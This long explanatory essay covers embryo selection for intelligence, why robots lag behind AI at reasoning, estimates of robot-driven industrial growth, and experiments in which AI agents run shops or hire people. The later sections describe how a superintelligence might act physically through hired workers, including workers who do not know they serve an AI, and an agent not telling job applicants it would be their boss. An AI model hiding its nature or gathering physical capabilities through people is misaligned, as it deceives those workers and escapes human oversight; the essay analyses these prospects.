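Herasight's measured result is close to the critic's ceiling. The corrected result is above it, perhaps because the ceiling was also based on imperfect tests. So the two sides disagree less about the size of the gain than their tone suggests. They disagree more about whether to trust the predictor and whether a gain of 6 or 7 points is large.

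For comparison, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. According to the critical essay, a person who takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, gets scores that differ by 8 points on average. That comparison is a little unfair, because test errors cancel out over many children and a real average gain would not. For one family, though, luck still matters more than the score used to choose the embryo. If siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, which is typical, and selection adds the full 7.3 points on average, there is still about a 30% chance that an embryo picked at random would have grown into the more intelligent child. Ten healthy embryos is also an optimistic number, and some transfers fail.

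Another scientific objection, apart from the size of the effect, is that a polygenic score can reflect a family's circumstances as well as a child's own genes, because parents who pass on certain variants may also provide more books or live near better schools. Embryos of the same couple would share those advantages, so that part of the score does not help in choosing between them. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* attributes about half of the predictive power of such scores to differences between families. Herasight found that its score lost only about an eighth of its effect within families, but the company keeps the score's details secret, so outsiders cannot check why it does so much better.

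Several family studies have found a stranger problem. In UK Biobank, the genetic effects on IQ that act directly in a person have a correlation of −0.59 with the effects that seem to come through the parents. The critical essay treats this as a sign that the scores contain some distortion that nobody yet understands, rather than as evidence that variants helping a child who carries them would do harm when only the parents carry them. A company could be selecting partly on that distortion. Predictors also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the mostly European participants in the original genetic studies.

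Professional bodies have advised against the practice. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic screening was not ready for clinics, even for disease (ASRM, 2025). The society's ethics committee added in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) that nobody should use it to choose nonmedical traits. ESHRE, the European society for fertility specialists, calls individual predictions highly unreliable because the range of likely outcomes is so wide.

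### Waiting for the children to grow up

If parents choose an embryo in December 2026, the child will be born in 2027 and turn 20 in 2047. A researcher usually needs a few more years of training, so the first extra discoveries might come around 2050. Haldane's breeding programme would have the same delay in each generation, so four rounds would take about a century.

A proposed technique called iterated embryo selection would shorten the rounds. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn cells from them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that each round might take six months or less, so four rounds could take about two years. The resulting child would still have to grow up. After several rounds, the child would also be less closely related to the couple who raised it, unless the scientists used only that couple's cells, which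 would risk inbreeding.

Benson-Tilsen wants much larger gains than a few IQ points. He thinks humanity cannot safely create AI that outperforms people at everything unless it first has many people whose intelligence is about seven standard deviations above average, a level that roughly one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He considers changing the genome of eggs, sperm or embryos the most promising way to achieve this. His calculation starts from a published genetic score that explains over 12% of the differences in IQ, so IQ rises by about a third of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of the score. Raising the score by ten standard deviations would then raise IQ by more than three standard deviations, or about 50 points.

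This has the same weakness as predicting the IQ of someone with a doubled brain, because the score describes small differences among ordinary genomes, and nobody has ever had a genome ten standard deviations from the average. If half of the score's predictive power comes from family circumstances, the gain would be smaller even if the relationship stayed linear. Nobody can carry out the procedure yet, either. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main obstacle is giving an edited cell the right pattern of the chemical marks that control which genes are active as an embryo develops.

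Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen's most optimistic limit for editing genes in an adult brain is a gain of two or three standard deviations in intelligence. But many of the relevant genes have their effect before adulthood, and the editing tools are hard to deliver to enough cells and can damage DNA. Even after enhancement, an adult might need about ten years to master a new field.

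The most serious objection is that AI will solve the important problems before enhanced humans can. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay, who spent several years on the same research before switching to AI safety, replied that there isn't nearly enough time for even a single generation. AI models have since settled a mathematical problem that had been open since 1991, which makes it harder to believe that the important problems will still be unsolved when human researchers born in 2027 are old enough to work on them.

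Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably still time to raise a more capable generation, and he gives a reason to start even if there might not be. He argues that slowing down AI helps only if people can use the extra years, and that raising such a generation would be one way to use them. If governments held back the most powerful systems until the 2050s, a programme that began now would be ready, while one that began after the decision would be 20 years late. The strength of this argument depends on how likely such a long delay is, and on what the same money and scientists could do for AI safety in the meantime.

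Other readers suggested handing the problem to AI, which might find better predictors or work out how to reset the chemical marks on DNA. That could save years of laboratory work, but the children would still take just as long to grow up.

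## Why is AI better at mental work than at physical work, and will that last?

Machines became stronger than people long before they became good at reasoning, but they are still clumsy. AI models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while few people would trust a robot to work alone in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

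### A billion years of practice

Moravec's explanation, quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, was evolutionary. Our ancestors had to see and move well to survive, so natural selection improved those skills over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we have not mastered it. Moravec thought that reasoning isn't especially hard in itself and only seems hard because we are still beginners at it.

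His best example is arithmetic, at which early computers looked clever because people are so badly suited to it. In the later essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he notes that a person doing long sums uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If a designer rewired that brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would do a trillion calculations a second, a million times as many as early computers.

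A skill's age alone doesn't explain the pattern, as Erdil points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds a second condition, that improving at the skill must have greatly helped an animal survive or reproduce. Communicating well is of little use to an animal whose companions communicate badly, so natural selection did little to improve communication before humans had culture.

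Erdil also suggests that the paradox surprises us because we judge a task's difficulty partly by how much people differ at it. Mathematics looks harder than walking because some mathematicians are ten times as productive as others, while nearly everyone walks about equally well. But people may be equally good at walking because evolution has refined it for so long. If so, the first tasks AI takes over should include those at which the best people far outdo the typical person with the same training.

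Robots that do backflips seem to fit this. Speakers at a conference warned that many of these robots still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water (Fortune, 2025). Few people can do a backflip, but almost everyone can climb stairs. But a simpler explanation is that a backflip can be the same every time, on a flat floor with nothing in the way, while staircases and glasses vary.

Erdil also argues that the human genome is too small for evolution to have stored a billion years of experience in it connection by connection, which changes what Moravec's explanation implies. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take something like 100 terabytes to describe, and the genome holds less than one gigabyte. Evolution must instead have supplied a body, a general brain layout, some instincts and a good way of learning, and each child learns the rest. A machine therefore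 doesn't have to repeat all of evolution to become dexterous, but it does need an efficient way to learn and something to learn from.

### Is the paradox true?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the *Fact checking* essay in January 2026, objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Noughts and crosses is easy for both, and predicting hit songs is hard for both, but AI researchers find such tasks uninteresting and rarely discuss them. They concentrate on tasks that are easy only for people or only for computers, which makes it seem that whatever is hard for one is easy for the other.

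This is a good objection to using the paradox as a general law. It is weaker against the narrower observation that robots lag behind chatbots, which doesn't depend on which tasks are sampled.

Narayanan also warns against assuming that the lag will last. Recognising objects in pictures was once a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines. Around 2012 performance improved sharply, thanks to ideas mostly from the 1980s and graphics chips fast enough to use them. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough.

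His doubts about reasoning have proved less accurate. He thought AI was still far from replacing human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research, but the mathematical results of autumn 2026 came sooner than that view suggested. They do fit his suggestion that AI improves fastest where something can check its answers quickly and accurately. A proof checker does this for mathematics, while nothing comparable exists for legal arguments. On this view, AI's progress on a task depends mainly on whether feedback is fast and easy to get, and for much physical work it happens not to be.

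### Examples, practice and mistakes

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that builds AI models for robots, thinks AI is worse at physical work mainly because it lacks data. People have published enormous amounts of mathematics and computer code. They rarely write down how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because most people already know how and can't quite explain it.

The company tested this after the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 household tasks in September 2025 as a sort of Olympics for humanoid robots. The tasks included turning a sock inside out, spreading peanut butter and opening a lock with a key. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company's engineers took a model that had already learned from many kinds of robot movement and trained it further on demonstrations of each task, usually less than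 nine hours' worth. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. The engineers also trained a model that had not previously learned from robot movements. It failed every task and on average completed only 9% of each.

The company changed what the model had learned beforehand, not the robot's hands, so this is fairly strong evidence that data matter. It is weaker evidence that data are enough, because a robot that fails half the time is too unreliable to be useful.

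Collecting more data is slow. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games of Go inside a computer, but a robot practises in real time and can break things. Most of these robots learn by copying a person who steers them through the task hundreds of times. Holson said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* (July 2026) that each step towards more varied conditions seems to take about ten times as much data. Simulators help, but a robot that succeeds in a simulator may still fail with a real sponge.

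*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a further weakness of copying. A small error puts the robot in a position that no demonstrator was in, so it has no example to follow and is likely to make a larger error. One remedy is to let the robot make mistakes and have experts show it what to do from there, but that takes even more of their time.

Long jobs also demand very high reliability. If a robot gets each step right with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the job, it finishes *n* steps with probability

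*p*^*n*.

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time. To finish 99% of such jobs, it would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a long computer program, but a programmer can test the program and restore an earlier version, while a robot can't undo breaking a glass. Moravec complained in *Robots That Rove* (1985) that a mobile robot roams the world "looking for just the combination that will mess up your plan".

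These explanations are mostly compatible with the evolutionary one. Evolution may explain why a child learns to use a spoon from so few examples, and scarce data may explain why a robot, which learns less efficiently, has not caught up. But they lead to different predictions. If data are the main shortage, companies could close much of the gap by paying for more demonstrations. If the brain has a much better way of learning to move, they might spend heavily and still need a new idea.

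### Robots at the end of 2026

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* (April 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of Epoch AI estimate how many robots the world made in the previous year and give the recent doubling time of annual production.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
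| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 64,000 in 2026. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They write that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work.

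Commercially useful robots mostly work in fixed conditions. The November 2026 survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* ranks robots on a scale from 0, where a person controls every movement, to 5, where a robot can cope with any home or workplace. Much of modern factory automation is at level 1, with arms that repeat single skills. At level 2, robots do a whole predefined task almost perfectly in a controlled setting, but an unfamiliar object or a change in lighting can make them fail. Newer models that respond to spoken or written requests reach level 3, where they can do jobs with several steps but still need a person on call. The survey found no evidence of sustained, unattended work at level 4 across any broad range of conditions.

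Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of Holson's 15 tasks within about three months, though Holson had expected the hardest to take a year or more. But the company ran the tests itself after training the robots on the same tasks, and Holson thinks a different table, sock or lamp might make them fail. Their 52% success rate is therefore probably higher than it would be in an unfamiliar home. In October 2025, Posa wrote in *Physical Learning for Robotics* that robots could not match even a toddler's dexterity.

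Robots don't have to be as fast as people to be useful. A robot that worked around the clock at a third of a person's speed would do as much in a day as someone on an eight-hour shift. But it would save little money if somebody had to stand beside it in case it got stuck.

### Do robots need a sense of touch?

Rodney Brooks, whose insect-like robots challenged symbolic AI in the 1980s and 1990s, now argues that the companies building humanoids are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he objected in particular to plans by Tesla and Figure to teach robots by showing them videos of people using their hands.

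Brooks starts from three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. He argues that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited the task, though admirers often say the machines learned everything from raw data. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods telephone engineers developed to keep speech intelligible. Image systems keep neighbouring points of a picture together and look for the same pattern everywhere, a design borrowed from the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models begin with writing, which people invented to store language. But nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, send it elsewhere and play it back.

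Touch supplies a lot of information. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip, and biologists have found 15 families of nerve cells involved in touch. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long, although she can still see and feel the rest of her hand.

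The experiment shows how much a person relies on touch, but its subject had only minutes to adapt to losing it after a lifetime of using it. One reader of Brooks's essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and well short of what factory work or nursing requires. Her case suggests that vision can replace touch for many everyday tasks, though perhaps not for finding keys in a bag.

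Holson's tasks were a better test. He works with Brooks at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI, and he chose several of the tasks because he thought robots would need more than cameras to do them. Physical Intelligence's robots had no force sensors, yet they inserted the key and spread the peanut butter. A camera on the wrist showed how much the knife bent and the bread sagged, and the model apparently learned to judge force from that. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do.

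This counts against the general claim that dexterity requires touch. It doesn't refute Brooks's criticism of Tesla and Figure, because Physical Intelligence taught its robots by steering them rather than showing them videos of human hands. The gripper also limited the robots in two of the hardest tasks. It was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool, which Holson's rules didn't allow.

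Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, takes the opposite view from Brooks. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that control has been the bottleneck. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and they have used remotely controlled machines to operate on patients and build structures on the seabed. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks that have no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work with a crude hand, a good enough AI should be able to do the same work with it.

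Binder's examples suggest an experiment that would help show whether the AI or the hardware limits a robot. Researchers could have a skilled operator control the robot's hands while seeing only its camera pictures. If the operator can do a job that the AI can't, the AI is the limit. If the operator fails too, the hands or sensors probably are, although a machine might eventually learn to use them better than any person. Researchers could also train two robots that are identical except that one has touch sensors in its fingertips, and compare them on objects that neither has handled before. If Brooks is right, touch should give a large advantage, especially where the cameras can't see.

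Holson has since published harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. The robot must help a person carry a coffee table through a door, take out the rubbish, and get into a car and fasten its own seat belt. Several of these tasks involve large forces or contact with a moving partner, so Brooks would find success with cameras alone harder to explain than success with peanut butter.

Brooks also warns that full-sized walking robots are dangerous when they fall, a problem that better hands would not solve. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions the same gives it eight times the mass. Because that mass also falls twice as far, the robot can hit the ground or a person with about 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized robot when it is walking. He expects that robots with wheels and simpler hands will take over most of the work,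 and that people will still call them humanoids.

### Why factories would follow data centres

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider what would happen if AI systems could direct physical work as well as people can. Robots could then build factories that made more robots, and industry would grow faster and faster. They expect this growth to start later than AI's improvement of itself, and to be slower at first.

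They expect AI to automate physical work later, partly for reasons already discussed, such as the shortage of data. They add that AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical work and happens entirely on computers. An AI system could therefore automate AI research before it could automate a building site.

Robotics advances more slowly partly because robots take longer to copy than AI models. Once a company has trained a model, it can run millions of copies at once, but even after designing a perfect robot, it would need years to build millions. The underlying technologies also improve at different speeds. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that AI software doubles in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years.

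They describe three stages. People first do physical work under an AI's detailed instructions, then robots replace them, and finally very small machines build things atom by atom. For the second stage, they estimate a robot doubling time, which is how long robots and factories take to double in number by building more of themselves.

One estimate asks how quickly today's factories produce enough to pay for more factories:

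doubling time = value of the equipment and buildings / value they add each year.

American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so the answer is about two years. The other estimate asks how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own price:

doubling time = cost of a robot / value of its work each year.

An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar multiply this by three because a robot could work day and night, and by two because AI would direct it as well as the best workers. The robot's work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

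Both figures then need adjusting, and the adjustments bring them together.

| | Factories | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | About 2 years | About 5 months |
| Reasons for a longer time | Large factories can take over a year to build | Robot makers would need new factories, and building them in a hurry costs more, which raises the figure to 1–2 years |
| Reasons for a shorter time | Better management by AI could raise output two to four times | AI would replace the human planners and engineers who may account for half the cost |
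| Result | About 1 year or less | About 1 year or less |

### Which assumptions carry the result?

The factory estimate falls from two years to one only because of the gain from AI management, which nobody has measured. The calculation also ignores that new factories could start building others as soon as they were finished, which would shorten the doubling time from about 2.1 years to 1.4. It leaves out wear on equipment too. If a tenth of the equipment needed replacing every year, the doubling time would rise again to about 1.8 years.

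The humanoid estimate is more fragile, and Davidson and Hadshar give it less weight. It uses the price of today's robots but assumes that they can do any physical job as well as a person. If the robots were only as productive as the average worker, the initial doubling time would rise from five months to ten. If they could also work only one shift a day, it would rise to two and a half years, before allowing for new factories. Davidson and Hadshar call their whole analysis rough, and their appendix ends by putting the initial doubling time at "a few years", longer than the main text's estimate of about one year.

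Binder reached a similar answer from much more detailed data, the American government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder used them to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and reinvested everything they made. Output would double about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Growth would hardly slow even if robots and computer chips cost ten times as much, because they would be a small part of total output. The price of a humanoid is therefore less important than it looks in Davidson and Hadshar's calculation.

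Such an economy could grow so fast because it would never run out of workers. Today an extra factory is of little use without people to staff it, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Even if an automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

The two analyses agree partly because they share their most important assumption, that AI can control machines as well as people control their bodies. Robots that succeed at household tasks half the time are far from that. A person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), an interview with Binder, on an online forum raised a related objection, that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

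Others object that robots need energy and materials as well as factories. A factory that runs on solar panels can't double faster than the panels collect the energy needed to make their replacements, which takes roughly a year with current technology. Binder finds that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Some critics think these doubling times are too long, since duckweed can double in a couple of days on sunlight and a superintelligence might design something equally fast.

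Davidson and Hadshar expect growth in the number of robots to speed up. Judging by other industries, they think the number would double between one and five times before robots became cheap enough for the growth rate to double. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling took a year, ten doublings (about a thousandfold increase) would take 5.4 years, instead of ten years at a constant rate. If the first doubling took two years, they would take nearly 11. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doublings might eventually take days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

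In January 2026, Davidson discussed the subject again with the philosopher Will MacAskill in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world*. They kept the three stages and returned to weekly doublings, but they also discussed why the case for runaway growth is stronger for physical industry than for software, which the 2025 analysis had not emphasized. Binder's work suggests that one reason may be that robots could multiply by building more of the same factories, while software can improve itself only if people or AIs keep having new ideas.

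### When might physical work catch up?

Forecasters have sometimes expected machines to master physical work before mental work. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers expected machines to outdo people at driving a truck by 2027, at writing a bestselling book by 2049 and at surgery by 2053. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. That date covers mental and physical tasks together, so it doesn't show whether the expected gap between them had changed.

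More recent forecasts usually predict that AI will automate mental work before physical work. In December 2024, Erdil expected AI to automate much of mathematics, scientific research and programming before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. The first half of that forecast has held up well, since AI now writes most of the leading AI companies' code.

Forecasts for robots have moved too. Holson used to think useful home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He hasn't shortened the estimate further because a product can take many years to follow a successful demonstration. The self-driving car company Waymo was testing on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. He thinks the main obstacles now are reliability and safety. Brooks thinks profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. Both forecasts could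 be right, because a home robot with wheels and a simple gripper would satisfy Holson without contradicting Brooks.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, expects a much shorter delay. In Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, superintelligent systems would at some point be held back by their inability to affect the physical world directly. They would then devote extensive resources to robotics and create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories.

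Denain and Rivière estimate how fast humanoid production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and money were no obstacle. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. The tightest limit is the supply of precision gearboxes. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the entire current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

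Even 10 million robots, each working three shifts, would replace only about 30 million people, and billions of people do physical work. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots that build other robots. A superintelligence might find a design with fewer gearboxes or organise the work much better, but it would still have to start with existing buildings and machines. Ford took eight to ten months to convert one large plant from petrol to electric vehicles, so building a robot economy within months would mean beating that time at many car plants and gearbox factories at once.

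## What could a superintelligence do without robots of its own?

Until capable robots are plentiful, a superintelligence would have to act through people and existing machines. Digital agents already do this on a small scale by paying people or persuading them to help for free, ordering goods and services, and operating networked machines.

Ordering goods is mostly a way of paying people without dealing with each of them, since a customer who buys 500 chairs never meets the carpenters. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment that began in December 2025, AI agents bargained over employees' belongings and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then had to bring in the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, and hand them over.

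A networked machine responds at once and can work through the night, but it does only the job it was designed for. An agent can use such machines to turn down the heating in an office block or run some experiments in an automated laboratory. It can't use them to unblock a sink, because the tools for that aren't networked. People are much more versatile, so agents turn to them for most physical work.

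*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that software in ride-hailing and logistics already assigns people tasks, puts the tasks in order and sets performance targets. But managers at those companies still decide what the business is for and how to run it. Since 2025, a few experiments have handed most of those decisions to an AI agent as well.

### A shop and a café with AI managers

The first of these businesses was a small fridge in Anthropic's office. The AI agent that ran it, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web and send emails requesting physical work. The emails went only to Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup whose employees restocked the fridge and also played the wholesaler. The shop did badly, so in a second phase Anthropic added more tools and a second AI agent as Claudius's boss. The agents still needed substantial human support, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail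 Store Run Entirely by AI*.

In one of its later, larger experiments, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Stan (2026) recounts in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna watches the shop through security cameras.

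Some of the mistakes were basic. SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna did not tell applicants at their interviews that their boss would be an AI, and scheduled nobody to work on opening day. One of the new employees came in at the last minute. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan after making a mistake with a website's list of countries.

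The dismissal in Stan's title needed a lot of human help. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after this prompt, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. By August the shop had made sales but no profit.

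In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, hires the baristas and orders supplies. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they told it the eggs would probably explode. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also bought 6,000 napkins and placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours. A barista interviewed for Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* said the pay was good, but that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself.

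The café drew 50 to 80 curious customers a day in its first weeks. By November it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and running the AI often cost at least as much as the day's revenue, as Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*.

These cases show that people will accept a job under an AI manager, at least when a company legally employs them and guarantees their pay, as Andon Labs does for Luna's staff. The cases are much weaker evidence of how well a superintelligence would manage people. By Bostrom's definition, it would be better at management than the best human managers, and it would presumably avoid mistakes such as failing to check whether a kitchen had a stove.

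### Hiring strangers by the task

An agent can also find workers without running a business. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and pay people to do them. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver more beer when it noticed that beer was running low.

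Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 public listings on the site about two weeks after it opened. Only 99 had come through the channels meant for software. A person could have been behind some of those, and agents could have posted others through the ordinary web page, so the true number of listings from agents could be higher or lower. The listings had attracted 50,953 applications, or about 168 each, and typically offered $25. Those who posted them had marked only 37 as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker hired.

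*Wired* reporter Reece Rogers tried the site for two days and earned nothing. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, one agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated over delivering flowers. He also took a taxi to collect flyers that weren't ready. Every task he tried was advertising for an AI startup.

So the site had enough willing people, at least for small jobs, but in its first weeks it lacked agents with enough money and useful work to offer. A superintelligence might have plenty of both, since it could earn money by writing software and would know which physical tasks were worth paying for.

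### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

If AI systems directed most physical work, the effect might be much larger than a few shops suggest. In their Forethought analysis of an industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar call the first stage AI-directed human labour. They imagine workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch and advise them as they work. The AI would also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects.

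Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains,

2 × 3 × 2 = 12,

and round the result down. The table sets their figures beside more cautious and more generous ones, based mostly on the studies they cite.

| Source of the gain | Their figure | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
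| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| All three multiplied | 12 | about 4 | about 14 |

The figure for workers comes from studies of how much output varies between people in the same firm. In one study, mostly of manual jobs, a worker three standard deviations above average produced 1.6 times the average, and in another 1.9 times. If output follows a bell curve, about one worker in 740 is that productive. An AI could teach the others that worker's methods, but it couldn't give them the same strength, steady hands or ten years of practice. In a steelworks or chemical plant, the equipment may determine the rate of output whatever the workers do. Davidson and Hadshar round up to 2 partly because an AI might find methods that even the best workers don't know.

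Productivity varies more between firms than between workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. In the studies they cite, a firm two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. They chose two standard deviations rather than three because AI could not quickly improve a firm's equipment. But even at that level, part of a firm's lead may come from newer machines, a good location or a well-known brand, none of which an AI manager could copy.

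The last doubling would come from office workers who moved to manual jobs after AI took over their old ones. Davidson and Hadshar say only that this "could easily be another 2X". The premise that office work would go first has some support. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), AI models judged that agents could do substantial parts of 81.8% of managers' tasks, but only 12.3% of tasks in elementary occupations such as labouring. (Luna and Mona make the figure for managers look generous.)

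Doubling the number of manual workers might not double output, because two people can't use one drill at the same time. In a common textbook model, if the amount of equipment is fixed, output is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power of about 0.6, so doubling the workers multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Former accountants would also need training, and some would be unable or unwilling to do the work.

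Multiplying the gains assumes that they don't overlap. Suppose a top firm produces three times as much as an average one, and a factor of 1.5 comes from hiring better workers. Its organisation then accounts for a factor of only 2. Combined with the doubling from more productive workers, that makes 4 rather than 6. The gains could also reinforce each other, since a quick worker on an assembly line achieves little until somebody reorganises the rest of the line. Davidson and Hadshar themselves seem to doubt the sixfold gain from better workers and management. When they estimate how fast factories could build more factories, they call it aggressive and use a gain of two to four times instead.

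David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, objects that the estimate for workers may be much too low. Davidson and Hadshar assume that productivity follows a bell curve, but he thinks it is more unequal, with the best workers many times better than the average. The shape of the curve matters little if the spread is small. If each standard deviation multiplied output by 1.2 instead of adding 0.2, the worker three standard deviations up would produce 1.7 times as much as a typical worker rather than 1.6. Manheim's objection depends on a much wider spread. Davidson and Hadshar mention one in a footnote to their appendix, from a study in which such a worker was worth 25 times the median in dollars. That is believable for salespeople but not for bricklayers, since nobody lays bricks 25 times as fast as the average bricklayer.

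A tenfold gain is therefore possible, though several of the assumptions behind it favour a high estimate for manual work in a rich country. The gain could be larger in poor countries, where firms and workers are further from the best in the world. Even the cautious estimate of a fourfold gain would be extraordinary if it came within a few years, because an economy growing by 3% a year takes 47 years to quadruple.

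### What people can refuse to do

All these figures are based on the assumption that people do what the AI tells them. They might refuse, resign or go on strike, especially if an earpiece corrected their every movement. A superintelligence could offer higher pay or better arguments, but some people would still object to working for it if they knew they were doing so. They might not know, however. Mehta and Deshkumar found that RentAHuman labelled nearly every poster as human, including all of those who used the software channels.

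People also misunderstand instructions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that agents often ask people to supply missing information, approve an irreversible step or move an object. It warns that people may misjudge the risk, or approve whatever an agent recommends confidently. A superintelligence could write clearer instructions than anyone else, but a tired person could still misread them.

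The law sets other limits. An AI agent has no legal identity, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains, so any contract with a worker must be with someone else, such as the agent's developer or the company that owns the account. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their work closely. An AI that directed each movement would control workers far more closely, so its owner might well have an employer's duties. Governments could also ban such work.

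Better management also can't make people move or read much faster. To a mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, waiting one minute for someone to finish a task would be like waiting nearly 17 hours. It could use that time to plan, or direct thousands of people at once, but each person's task would still take a minute.

### A borrowed body

Luna's web page, *On Running a Real Business*, lists a body first among the things the agent lacks, because it can't stock shelves or move furniture. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people gains all their physical capabilities, such as driving cars and moving objects. On that view, Luna has the physical capabilities of the several people it has hired.

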